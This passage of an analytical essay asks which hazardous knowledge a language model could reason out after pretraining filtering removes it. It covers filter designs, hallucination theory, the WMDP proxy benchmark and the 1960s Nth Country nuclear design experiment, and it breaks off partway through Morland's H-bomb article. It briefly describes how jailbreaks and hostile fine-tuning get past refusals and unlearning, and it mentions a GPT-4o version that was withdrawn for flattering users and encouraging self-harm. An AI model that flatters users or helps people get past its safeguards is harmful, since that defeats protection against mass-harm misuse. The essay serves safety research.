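# Which hazardous knowledge can be reasoned out from general science and which must be learned

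## What filtering removes and which kinds of knowledge are at issue

Pretraining filtering removes selected documents or passages from the text that a language model first learns from. Developers use it, or consider using it, to keep a model ignorant of hazardous knowledge, which here means knowledge in nuclear physics, chemistry, biology or cybersecurity that would materially help someone cause mass harm. The method assumes that a model will not know what it never read. This is nearly true for some hazardous knowledge, but other hazardous knowledge follows from textbook science, which no developer wants to remove.

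Baking is a harmless example. If a developer removes every recipe, cookbook and baking forum from the training text but leaves the chemistry in, the model can still explain why dough rises: yeast ferments sugars, gluten traps the gas, and warmth speeds up fermentation until the heat kills the yeast. It cannot work out from the chemistry how many minutes a loaf of a given flour needs in a given oven. Somebody has to test that or read the notes of somebody who did. Kneading takes practice, however much the baker has read. The question for hazardous knowledge is how much can be reasoned out from general science, like why dough rises, how much must come from trials or records of them, like the baking time, and how much takes practice, like kneading.

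### How a model gets its knowledge

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. During pretraining, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text drawn mostly from the internet. After each batch of text, a training program adjusts the weights to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. Facts build up in the weights gradually because the same statements recur in the text. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers planted fictional facts in the training text and tracked the probability the model assigned to them. Each encounter raised that probability slightly, but the gain faded unless the fact appeared again.

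Models are more likely to learn facts that appear often in their training text, but there is no clean threshold. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026), a study of low-precision training, reports that models trained on natural text rarely learn facts they have seen eight times or fewer, and that most of the learning happens between about 10 and 100 exposures. But *LMEnt* (2025), which traces what models know back to their training text, found that models learn some facts that occur in only one to ten passages over a long stretch of training. A filter that misses a few copies of a document may therefore still keep a model from learning what the document says, but its designers can't count on it. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) also points out that texts about other things may hold enough information for a correct answer or an educated guess.

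Models seem to learn methods differently from facts. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) traced the answers of two models back to the training documents that had influenced them most. For factual questions, those documents often contained the answer, and each question drew on a largely separate set. For simple mathematical problems, the influential documents usually lacked the answer but often demonstrated the method, in formulae or code, and the same document tended to help with many problems of the same type. The models were small by present standards and the mathematics was easy, but the finding suggests why facts are easier to filter out than methods. Deleting the pages that state a fact can remove it, but a model can still learn a method from other examples that remain.

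### What a filter does

The crudest filter is a list of words. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, used one as the first of two stages. They had a language model extract characteristic terms from about 24,000 scientific papers on sensitive biology, then searched every training document for those terms. More than 90% of the documents contained fewer than two of the terms and passed without further review. The rest went to a classifier, a small model that the team had trained on labelled examples to separate sensitive papers from ordinary biology. According to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a plain-language account by the research group that led the work, the list had about 6,000 terms and the pipeline processed more than 400 million documents. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training, because the word search takes almost none and the classifier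 ran only on documents the search had flagged.

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compared a wider range of detectors. The one that needed the least compute matched names from a list and measured how densely they occurred. Another weighted words and word pairs, and a third was a small language model trained on labelled examples. A fourth, a large model that checked each document against written rules, needed the most compute, too much to run over a whole training corpus. A fifth method used a "canary" model specialised in harmful text. If a document was much more predictable to the canary than to an ordinary model, it was probably harmful.

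Whichever detector it uses, the developer has to choose a threshold and remove the documents that score above it. Lowering the threshold catches more of the dangerous material but also removes a good deal of ordinary chemistry and biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that filtering at this scale is costly and can damage the quality of the dataset.

Removing a whole document also discards harmless text when only one paragraph is hazardous. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. In one variant, the model still reads the flagged tokens but is not trained to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaces them. They chose this approach partly because of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that trained on English documents but picked up basic French, apparently from phrases quoted in them.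 Removing that French by filtering whole documents would have meant discarding a lot of English.

As far as outsiders can tell, developers' use of filtering lags behind the research. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of a recent model, describes removing duplicates, sexual content and personal data before training, and leaves filters for specific harms to future work. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes curating pretraining data to limit specialised dangerous knowledge as an open research question.

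### Why not simply train the model to refuse

Most deployed models decline dangerous requests because developers train them to after pretraining, but the knowledge stays in the weights. Rathi and Radford state a strong form of the common view, that pretraining gives a model its capabilities more or less indiscriminately and later training only brings them out in usable form. A user can get past the refusal with a cleverly worded prompt (a "jailbreak"), and so can anyone able to fine-tune the model, that is, to continue its training briefly on examples of their own. Researchers have also tried "unlearning", which is further training meant to erase a subject from a finished model. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) judge that the best unlearning methods withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning when independent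 teams attack them.

A company that runs a model on its own servers has other defences. It can screen questions and answers, ban users, and withdraw a model. In April 2025, OpenAI returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outsiders found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. These defences don't work for an open-weight model, whose weights anybody can download. Users can run it on their own machines and switch off any screening that came with it, and copies stay in circulation even if the developer withdraws the model, so any protection must be in the weights. Casper and colleagues contrast the GPT-4o episode with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with more than three million downloads a month, which the company could not recall.

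Filtering could protect a model even after an attacker strips away its refusals, because the model would still lack the hazardous knowledge. The attacker can fine-tune that knowledge back in, but this takes documents that contain it, whereas restoring suppressed knowledge may take only a few examples. O'Brien and colleagues expect good documents to be the bottleneck. They also suspect that filtering works better on precise scientific or engineering facts, which come from a small subset of documents that a filter can find, than on propensities such as rudeness or a readiness to go along with harmful requests. These propensities don't require precise knowledge, so they have no such small set of sources to remove.

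### Derivable, contingent, explicit, tacit

*Derivable knowledge* is knowledge that someone can work out from general principles with a feasible amount of reasoning or computation. The best opening move in chess follows from the rules, but it is not derivable in this sense because nobody can compute it. A *contingent fact* is one that general principles leave open, so someone has to observe, measure or read it. For example, the usual distance between railway rails is 1,435 millimetres, which cannot be derived from mechanics because trains also run well on other gauges.

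Most practical tasks require both knowledge that can be reasoned out from general science and particulars that must be learned. A baker can't work out an exact baking time from chemistry, but can rule out two minutes and two days, and so needs fewer trial loaves. A model that knows the general science but not the particulars may likewise be able to narrow down the answer without reaching it. Developers can do little about that head start. Chen and colleagues note that generic scientific information serves legitimate and malicious users alike, and they leave open how precisely a filter can target the harmful part.

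Knowledge also differs in how it passes from one person to another. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) takes its definitions from Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who wrote about the knowledge needed to make nuclear weapons. *Explicit knowledge* is "information or instructions that can be formulated in words or symbols", so people can store, copy and send it in documents or files. *Tacit knowledge* "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". People acquire it through practice or from someone who already has it, preferably in person.

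The bracket in that second definition matters because some skill may be impossible to put into words, while some is tacit only because nobody has written it down. Bakers used to judge kneaded dough by feel, but many now also teach a test in which you stretch a small piece to see whether it thins to a translucent sheet without tearing. Once a rule like that is in print, it can appear in training text, and a filter can remove it. Filtering makes no difference to skill that was never written down, which the model lacks either way.

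### Reasoning it out, looking it up, trying it

A model that never saw a recipe might still hand its user a good baking time, in any of three ways.

The model might reason the answer out, either in a single step or through inference-time reasoning, the often lengthy working that a trained model produces before it answers. Only this counts as derivation, and it can succeed only where the knowledge is derivable from what the model has. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) examines a borderline case, whether a model could recover censored knowledge by piecing together hints scattered over many innocent documents. If a hundred memoirs mention when the bread went in and when the family ate it, a model may infer the baking time without ever having read a recipe. This is real inference, but it relies partly on contingent facts that the filter left in the data, so its success is little evidence of what follows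 from chemistry. Casper and colleagues list among the field's open questions the broader one of whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from data that a filter has approved.

Many models now search the web or read files that a user supplies, so a model might find and pass on information it doesn't know. To separate knowing an answer from finding it, O'Brien and colleagues wrote a test with a "closed-book" mode, where the model has only its weights, and an "open-book" mode, where the prompt includes a passage containing the answer. They also argue that if a search tool can find the text, the user could have searched without the model, so the uplift (the improvement in a person's performance that comes from using an AI system) is probably limited. I would not rely too heavily on this argument, since human experts search their own subject better than novices do. Casper and colleagues think it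 plausible that a model that knows a field also searches it better than one that doesn't, but they knew of no direct test in large models.

The model might instead find the answer by experiment. It proposes forty minutes, someone bakes the loaf and reports that it is raw in the middle, and the model proposes fifty. The missing fact comes from the test bake. Anything that can tell a right candidate answer from a wrong one is called a verifier. Proof checkers, running programs and laboratory tests are all verifiers, and they differ enormously in speed and cost.

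A lookup requires documents, and an experiment requires materials, equipment or a computer. Access to these can be controlled outside the model. Derivation requires only the model and general science, so a developer who wanted to prevent it by filtering would have to remove the general science.

### Testing with harmless stand-ins

Testing whether a filter has worked requires asking the model questions. Publishing a list of dangerous questions and answers would help attackers, so researchers use a *proxy benchmark*, a test of related but harmless knowledge. Rathi and Radford also needed a proxy because their models were too small to show any measurable dangerous ability. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, and tested the models with medical exam questions.

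The usual proxy for hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) describe it as 3,668 multiple-choice questions in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, written by specialists at a cost of more than $200,000. They sort knowledge into green (general science, to be kept), yellow (specialist and closer to misuse) and red (directly dangerous). All the questions are yellow. Each concerns a "precursor, neighbor, or component" of red knowledge, in the hope that a model without the yellow knowledge will also lack the red. If the red knowledge were a secret bread recipe, questions about caring for yeast cultures and making rolls might be a fair proxy. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and the team dropped any that a specialist flagged as sensitive.

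Li and colleagues kept 122 of the dropped questions, all in biosecurity, as a private test. Two models scored about as well on these as on the public biosecurity questions. This supports using the public questions as a proxy, though the sample was small and the models date from 2023.

Test scores need careful interpretation. With four options, blind guessing gets 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer in the biology part gets 46%. They cut that part down to 868 questions that other models could not guess from the options alone, and made a second version that scores each answer separately, so the model never sees the options side by side. Li and colleagues warn that a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to put the pieces of knowledge together in the right order. They argue that a low score means the model likely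 lacks the knowledge needed to help someone cause harm. But they counted whichever of the four letters the model rated most probable as its answer, without letting it reason first. This measures what the model can recall immediately, so a model that fails might still reach some of the answers if it had time to reason.

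## What follows from theory and what has to be observed

If a model can rebuild some of what a filter removes, a developer might try keeping scientific laws and removing only contingent facts, which the model could not recover by reasoning. Existing filters, such as those of O'Brien and colleagues and Rathi and Radford, instead select texts by subject, regardless of whether they contain general principles or particular facts. The proposed filter would leave textbooks alone, but the developer would first need a way to distinguish laws from contingent facts.

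### Laws and accidents

The distinction is clearest in physics. Physicists describe a system with dynamical laws, which determine how it changes, and initial conditions, which specify how it started. Newton's laws give the path of a thrown ball, but only once somebody has measured its position and velocity on leaving the hand. The physicist Eugene Wigner built on this division in his Nobel lecture (Wigner, *Events, Laws of Nature, and Invariance Principles*, 1963). He also thought that people had made it for their own convenience. In a passage that Brading and Castellani (2009) reprint in *Classic texts*, he calls it an artifice by which people attribute the world's complexity to something "accidental", leaving a domain where simple laws hold.

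A statement can be true everywhere but only by accident. In *The Evolutionary Contingency Thesis*, the philosopher of biology John Beatty (1995) borrows an example from Bas van Fraassen: every solid sphere of gold is less than a hundred metres across. This is presumably true, but no law forbids a bigger one. Someone who knew only the laws of physics could work out that no gold sphere travels faster than light, but would have to look to learn how big the largest one is.

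Even a physics textbook contains numbers that somebody had to measure, such as the mass of the electron, which no accepted theory predicts. But these are few compared with what follows from them, so a filter could treat them as exceptions. In biology, a much larger share of the knowledge has to come from observation.

### Why biology holds more accidents than physics

The genetic code is the standard example. Cells build proteins from twenty kinds of amino acid, following instructions in genetic material that they read three letters at a time. The four letters give 64 possible triplets, most of which stand for one amino acid. Nearly all organisms use the same table to match triplets to amino acids. *The Origin of the Genetic Code* (Crick, 1968) sets out two extreme explanations. On the "stereochemical" theory, each amino acid physically fits its triplets, so the table had to come out as it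 did. If so, a good enough chemist could derive it. On the "frozen accident" theory, the triplets were assigned by chance in a common ancestor of all life, and the table has stayed fixed because any change would now alter many proteins at once. In that case, a chemist would have to look the table up or find it by experiment.

Crick leaned towards the view that the genetic code was an accident. He thought the code might be "frozen at a local minimum", meaning that it is better than similar codes, but that evolution reached it by a fairly random path and never tried all the alternatives. However, he called this account "too accommodating" because it could loosely explain anything, and he urged others to keep looking for chemical fits. Half a century of further work has not produced a compelling explanation for the code's particular assignments.

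The genetic code has a pattern even if it is an accident. Crick supposed that early life used only a few amino acids and that each new one took over triplets from an existing one. The change would have done the least damage when the two were chemically alike, so similar amino acids ended up with similar triplets. Someone with a good theory could predict that tendency without seeing the codon table, but could not fill in the table's 64 entries.

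Beatty argues that all of biology is like this. He holds that any generalisation about living things either belongs to mathematics, physics or chemistry (or follows from them plus initial conditions), or is distinctively biological and describes a contingent outcome of evolution. He means contingent in two senses. In the weaker sense, evolution can undo what it has made general. Under Mendel's first law, for example, each gene of a pair ends up in half of an organism's eggs or sperm. That equal split depends on genes, and in some species it is biased.

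The stronger sense is that evolution can start from the same point, under the same pressures, and produce different results. Mutations arise by chance, and there are usually several ways to solve a problem. Darwin believed that orchids descended from a common form, with a common need for cross-fertilisation and much the same insects available, yet evolved very different devices for luring or trapping those insects. A biologist who knew the ancestor and the need could predict that the flowers would be cross-fertilised, but would have to look at each species to see how.

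Philosophers still dispute the thesis. Sober (1997) agrees that evolution has no empirical laws but rejects Beatty's reasons. Brandon, in *Does Biology Have Laws?*, defends a weaker claim, that evolution produces contingent regularities, which is compatible with biology having some laws. *Laws of biological design* offers a counterexample, a geometric rule that certain biological structures obey even though evolution need not have produced those structures. Blount (2017), in *Replaying evolution*, describes an empirical disagreement as well. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould thought that a rerun of evolution would produce a different living world, while Simon Conway Morris holds that natural selection repeatedly produces the same solutions. If Conway Morris is right, more of biology is predictable in principle than Beatty allows. But even a strong tendency towards the same solutions would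 not be enough to predict the details of a particular organism.

### Why the distinction makes a poor filter

A filter has to act on text, and the same science can count as law or fact depending on how it is worded. Beatty's example is the Krebs cycle, a series of eight reactions by which most oxygen-using organisms get energy from food. A statement of which reactions follow from given starting substances, enzymes and temperatures is chemistry, but the statement that oxygen-using organisms run these reactions is a report of how evolution turned out. It has exceptions, since some organisms bypass two of the steps. Most textbooks give both statements in the same paragraph.

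Adding conditions to a biological generalisation doesn't make it clearer whether it follows from theory or has to be observed. Some of Beatty's critics suggest that Mendel's law would hold without exception if it were restricted to organisms with the right genes in the right environment. Beatty replies that each added condition brings the statement closer to describing a chain of chemical reactions, which makes it safer as a law but less distinctively biological. Mitchell's *Pragmatic laws* replaces the two-way division with several scales, including how stable the conditions behind a generalisation are. That seems right to me as a description of science, but under it the developer would have to choose yet another threshold.

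The larger problem is that a filter for contingent facts would delete the genetic code, Mendel's ratios and nearly all of anatomy, almost none of which is hazardous. Whether a fact is contingent affects whether a model could work it out again, but not whether it is dangerous. Developers therefore still have to choose what to delete by subject. The distinction is more useful afterwards, for judging which deletions are likely to last.

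### Arbitrary facts and the monofact rate

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, make a similar distinction for language models and quantify it. *Systematic* facts, such as 572 being less than 120,523, follow from rules that a model can learn, so it can get them right without having read them. *Arbitrary* facts follow no such rule. Their example is that a named person ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. If that statement is missing from the training text, a model can't work out from the rest of the text whether it is true.

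Their theory concerns hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. It relies on the *monofact rate*: the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training documents, n, where each document holds at most one fact. In a simplified setting, with error-free training data, they prove that with at least 99% probability

> hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts ÷ number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

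Suppose a model trains on a million lunch reports, 400,000 of which appear only once, and there are a million possible false reports for every true one. The last two terms are then 0.0003 and 0.007. If the model is perfectly calibrated, at least 39% of the lunch reports it generates will be false.

The first of the argument's three steps estimates how much is missing from the training data. If one report is removed from the data, it is new compared with the rest exactly when it appeared only once. The share of reports that appear once therefore estimates the chance that the next report from the same source will be absent from that data. If the share is 0.4, about 40% of future true reports will be new.

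The second step uses calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance. Kalai and Vempala apply this idea to language models by grouping together all the statements that a model produces with the same probability. The model is calibrated if that probability matches how often those statements occur, on average, in real text. Since about 40% of real reports are new, about 40% of a calibrated model's output must be reports it has not seen. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration because it rewards probabilities that match the text.

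In the last step, the model cannot distinguish true unseen reports from false ones. False ones vastly outnumber true ones, so nearly all of that 40% goes to falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala also show that the bound is about as high as it can be, by constructing a calibrated model whose hallucination rate stays at or below the monofact rate. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the relation in simulations. The results matched the prediction, according to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026), which extends the theory to scientific discoveries.

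In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the proof to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, for the first author's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They stress that only freshly pretrained models have to make these errors. Later training can teach a model to reply "I don't know" instead of guessing, but it won't teach the model the right date.

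The best theoretical support for pretraining filtering is that if a filter removes every copy and hint of an arbitrary fact, the model can only guess or decline to answer. A guess at someone's birthday, for example, is right about once in 365 tries.

The proof assumes, however, that all unseen candidates are equally likely to be true, and few technical facts are as arbitrary as a birthday. Kalai and Vempala concede that the assumption may fail for facts with a "mild systematic component". If someone eats the same lunch every day, a model can learn to predict it. Baking times are also partly predictable, because chemistry makes some far more likely than others. A filtered model does better than chance on facts like these, but we can't tell from the theorem how much better.

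The theorem also doesn't guarantee that models get systematic facts right. It only removes one statistical reason for errors, and a model can still get a fact wrong if it doesn't work out the answer. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 in ten separate trials how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered either "two" or "three". DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before answering, spelled out the word letter by letter and found the one D.

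### Following from a theory and being feasible to compute

An answer can follow from known rules and still take too much work for anyone to find, as with the best opening move in chess. Standard measures of information don't measure that work. Kolmogorov complexity, for example, is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. Given the rules of chess, a short program can find the best opening move by searching every possible game. By this measure the move adds almost no information to the rules, even though the program would never finish in practice.

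Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, argue that the standard measures go wrong because they assume an observer with unlimited computing power. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that was given only the rules of board games and learned to play them better than any human. The rules and the learning procedure are both short to describe, so by the standard measures AlphaZero learned almost nothing. Finzi and colleagues propose measuring what an observer with limited computing power can extract from data, so the same data can be informative to one observer and look like noise to another.

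Pseudorandom number generators are the extreme case. They stretch a short secret seed into a long string of digits, which anyone with the seed can easily compute. Cryptographers believe that without the seed, no feasible computation can distinguish a good generator's output from coin tosses. Kalai and colleagues similarly point out that an encrypted message has a definite decryption, but even a superhuman AI can't get around the computational difficulty of finding it.

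In most scientific problems, an observer who can't derive the exact answer can often still find a useful approximation. Finzi and colleagues discuss Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off. Someone who can't simulate every cell can still learn to recognise the shapes that form and predict how they will move and collide. In chaotic systems, exact long-range prediction fails, but an observer may still learn which outcomes are common.

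The difference matters to developers because it affects what a model may be able to work out later. If a model lacks a piece of knowledge only because deriving it takes too much computation, faster computers or better methods may put it within reach. More computing power alone will not supply a missing fact that has to be observed, such as a person's birthday.

### How much theory saves: a glaze recipe

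When theory narrows the options without settling them, one can measure how much work it saves. Suppose a potter wants to reproduce a lost glaze. The recipe involves ten choices, such as which minerals to use and how fast to cool the kiln, and each choice has four settings. That makes 4^10 = 1,048,576 possible recipes, of which only one gives the right glaze. Identifying it takes 20 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

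Now suppose that general chemistry rules out two of the four settings for every choice. This leaves 2^10 = 1,024 possible recipes, so 10 bits are still missing. Theory has eliminated more than 99.9% of the recipes but supplied only half of the information.

The number of trials the potter needs to work out the other half depends on the feedback. If each choice has its own visible effect, such as on colour or gloss, she can compare the two remaining settings for each choice and needs about ten comparisons. If the glaze only passes or fails as a whole, each failure rules out just one of 1,024 recipes, so she may need up to 1,024 trials, and about 512 on average.

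General science is most valuable where feedback is poorest. Without the chemistry, the potter who can judge each choice separately needs about thirty comparisons instead of ten, because finding the best of four settings takes three comparisons. The potter who sees only a pass or a fail faces up to 1,048,576 trials instead of 1,024.

Stray hints matter for the same reason. If a filter removes the recipe but misses an old letter that gives five of the ten settings, only 2^5 = 32 versions remain. At one firing a day, testing one version per firing would take almost three years for all 1,024, but a potter who fits a hundred test tiles into each firing needs eleven days. Real problems usually fall between the two kinds of feedback, because choices affect one another and a near miss gives some guidance.

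The example leaves out the potter's skill. If she applies the glaze unevenly, the right recipe may fail, and she may rule it out. A novice can't always tell a bad recipe from bad technique, so she may have to repeat trials that an expert would do once.

### Five classes of knowledge

To predict what a filter will achieve, it helps to separate knowledge by what someone would need to get it back, because a single division into laws and facts is too coarse.

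| Class | Harmless example | How someone could recover it | What removing the text achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap to derive | Which of two numbers is larger | Reasoning from general principles | Very little |
| Derivable at high cost | The best opening move in chess | Large computations, or a shortcut that gives an approximate answer | Protection that weakens as computing and methods improve |
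| Open until tested | The baking time for a given flour and oven | Trials, within a range that theory narrows | The model lacks the answer but can still suggest what to try |
| Recorded accidents of history | A birthday, the gauge of a railway | Finding a record | Lasting ignorance, if the filter also catches the hints |
| Skill | Kneading dough, applying glaze evenly | Practice, or a teacher | Nothing for the part that nobody has written down |

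The genetic code fits the fourth class if Crick was right that it arose by accident, but it is recorded in living cells as well as in books. Biologists first worked it out from cells by experiment, and others could do so again. Protecting a recorded accident therefore requires protecting every place that holds the record.

Knowledge can also move from one class to another. A better algorithm can greatly reduce the computation a derivation needs. Once someone publishes the result of a trial, other people can look it up, and there is new material for a filter to block.

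## Nuclear weapon designs reconstructed from open sources

People without access to nuclear secrets have twice tried to work out weapon designs and left good records of the attempt. In the 1960s, an American weapons laboratory had a few young physicists design an atomic bomb from published science. In the late 1970s, a journalist pieced together a description of the hydrogen bomb, a later and far more powerful weapon, from public documents, interviews and visits. The physicists relied mainly on theory and published measurements, while the journalist relied mainly on hints about what weapon designers had already done.

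### The Nth Country Experiment

By the spring of 1964, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had nuclear weapons, and American analysts called the question of who would follow the "Nth country problem". The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons for the government, decided to test how hard it would be for a newcomer to design one. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) describes a widespread postwar belief that the secret of the bomb would fit on a few pieces of paper. Most technical people thought that understanding was at least as important and much harder to pass on, but nobody had looked closely at the minimum a country would need.

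The laboratory gave the task to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates and agreed to spend half their time on it. Robert Selden joined full time in 1965. Pipkorn left in 1966 for a staff job at the laboratory, according to the National Security Archive (2025), a Washington research group that obtains and publishes government records.

Popular accounts understate what the three physicists knew. The summary of *No Experience Necessary* (Stober, 2003) describes them as having "no nuclear knowledge", but Dobson's doctoral research was on radioactive decay and the magnetism of atomic nuclei. Pipkorn had studied solids and Selden liquid helium. None of them had training in the more specialised physics the task required. At a later briefing, somebody asked James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the experiment's records, whether any three physicists could have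 done it. He suggested not, because the laboratory hired selectively and these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates.

The three could read anything unclassified. They could also ask the laboratory for calculations and experiments, which its staff had to base on the open literature. The staff were never to volunteer anything. By Frank's account, they would answer a question truthfully without mentioning that the three were on the wrong track. Every exchange with the overseeing committee was in writing, so that nobody could give anything away through a facial expression.

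The task covered only the design. The laboratory excluded engineering, fabrication and the production of nuclear material, which it called the first major technical problem. In the final report's cost estimate, the material was the main expense, at about $60 million for the plant and $10 million a year to run it.

Dobson and Selden submitted their final design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, nearly half of which went into writing the report. No device was exploded, but in April 1967 the laboratory's test group gave them the results of a hypothetical test. The two then toured government agencies, presenting their work in the style of a television news programme.

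### What the physicists had to work with

Dobson and Selden used published work as well as the laws of physics to develop their design. They began in the library, where Selden looked under one relevant subject heading after another. In an interview quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), Dobson said that what they found there "greatly reduces the amount of preliminary experimentation you'd have to do". Governments had published a great deal since 1945, partly to promote nuclear power. Much of the knowledge that only testing can settle was already in print because other people had done the tests.

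Some of what the physicists read may have been leaked secrets. The final report has a section on what they knew about nuclear weapons beforehand and on "possible security leaks" they noticed at the laboratory and in print. Government reviewers deleted the substance of that section and the whole bibliography before releasing the report. Without them, outsiders can't tell how much of the design came from reasoning, how much from published measurements, and how much from leakage, meaning withheld knowledge that reaches the test subject anyway.

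The physicists also had access to the staff and computers of a weapons laboratory. They could specify a calculation and receive the result, but not the computer program that produced it. This gave them a partial check on their work, which a small country would have had to provide for itself. The help depended on what they asked for, and Dobson and Selden later said that much of the difficulty lay in coming up with the right questions.

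### Knowing that it can be done

Dobson and Selden knew that a bomb was possible, which the wartime designers had not been sure of. Burr (2003), in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*, calls this knowledge the most important nuclear secret of all. He quotes General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime project and testified in 1945 that "the big secret" was "that the thing went off". Dobson also named it as the big advantage he and his colleagues had over their predecessors.

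The lost glaze from the previous section shows why so small a piece of information can be worth so much. Suppose that 1,024 recipes remain and each trial shows only whether a recipe works. One potter has seen a pot with the glaze, so she knows that one of the recipes must be right. Another has only heard a rumour of such a glaze and thinks it as likely as not that any of the recipes works. After 512 failures, the first potter knows that the answer is among the other 512. The second has to lower her estimate that there is an answer at all:

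> (1/2 × 1/2) ÷ (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2) = 1/3

She might sensibly give up, even though her next trial would be exactly as informative as the first potter's. Knowing that a solution exists justifies continuing to look for it, even though it doesn't show where the solution is.

Pretraining filtering can't realistically remove this kind of knowledge. Every history of the twentieth century shows that nuclear weapons work, and if a developer deleted the histories, a model would still learn this from novels and newspapers.

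### Whether the design would have worked

After their last briefing at Livermore, Frank told Dobson and Selden that their bomb "would have made a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) draws the strong conclusion from this remark that any country with a library, machined metal and electronics could design a nuclear weapon, and that lack of access to nuclear material holds countries back.

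In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) went back to the laboratory's 1967 summary report and found much less support for this. He points out that the released text shows only that the physicists believed in their design. In the surviving fragments of a critique, the laboratory scientists F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain report that the laboratory's own calculations disagreed with two of the physicists' figures, and that confidence in the expected yield (the energy of the explosion) seemed unwarranted. "The same order of magnitude" could also cover anything from a small fraction of the Hiroshima yield to several times as much. Wellerstein's hunch is that the bomb would have yielded a few kilotons at most.

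He also argues that American and Soviet designers trusted their calculations because they had corrected them against thousands of test explosions. Newcomers with a sound theory might still not know how far to trust its results. Critics had raised the same objection to the bomb that John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed on paper in the 1970s.

Records that the National Security Archive published in January 2025 show that the laboratory presented the experiment as a success, which gives some support to the physicists' belief that their design would work. In his introduction to the briefings, Frank listed only two statements that people could make in public, one of which was that the experiment had been successful. An internal State Department announcement from the same period describes the result as a workable design. Wellerstein had written that nothing in the summary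 report implied that anyone but the physicists expected the design to work. The records don't show what the laboratory counted as a success, and reviewers deleted nearly all the technical discussion.

They also deleted the answers that would best show what can be derived, including the physicists' reply when someone at a briefing asked what they would now tell their spies to steal. That reply would have identified what the physicists found hardest to work out for themselves.

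The design would probably have produced a nuclear explosion, but its designers probably could not have predicted the size of the explosion well. Making a bomb would be harder than designing one, because it takes tacit knowledge that the experiment did not require.

### Information that is secret from birth

Dobson and Selden needed security clearances even though their project used no secrets, because the law would treat anything they worked out about weapons as secret. Such information is called Restricted Data, a category Congress created in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of the nuclear material they need, and on the use of that material to generate energy, except for what the government has declassified. Most secrecy law protects documents that an official has decided to classify, but Restricted Data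 is "born secret", meaning that it is restricted from the start, no matter who produced it or how.

The government spelled this out when it sued the magazine *The Progressive* in 1979. In *'Born Classified'* (Goodale, 1979), the newspaper lawyer James Goodale quotes a brief in which the government argued that some of the disputed material might be the journalist's "original work product" but that this made no difference. Goodale objected that every invention combines public facts, so the rule would make any new idea about atomic weapons government property. He noted that, under the government's reading, a court could have banned Phillips's student paper.

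Born secrecy only makes sense if people can derive secrets for themselves. A rule that protected only official documents would not have covered Dobson and Selden's design, much as pretraining filtering does not remove what a model works out after training. But the government has enforced born secrecy inconsistently. According to Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021), it last classified privately produced nuclear weapons information in 2001. FAS's *H-Bomb History Published Over Government Objections* (2015) reports that officials asked the physicist Kenneth Ford for extensive changes to his history of the hydrogen bomb programme, which he had worked on, but did not try to compel him to make them.

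### How Morland assembled his article

In 1978, the editors of *The Progressive*, a small political monthly in Wisconsin, wanted to show that nuclear secrecy kept the public out of the debate about weapons without protecting anyone. They commissioned Howard Morland, a freelance writer and former air force pilot who had taken only a few science courses at university. He spent six months on the research. *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981) reports that he interviewed officials, toured weapons factories and museums, and read the Congressional Record. *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* (Wilson, 2021) adds that he interviewed weapons scientists and read encyclopedia articles.

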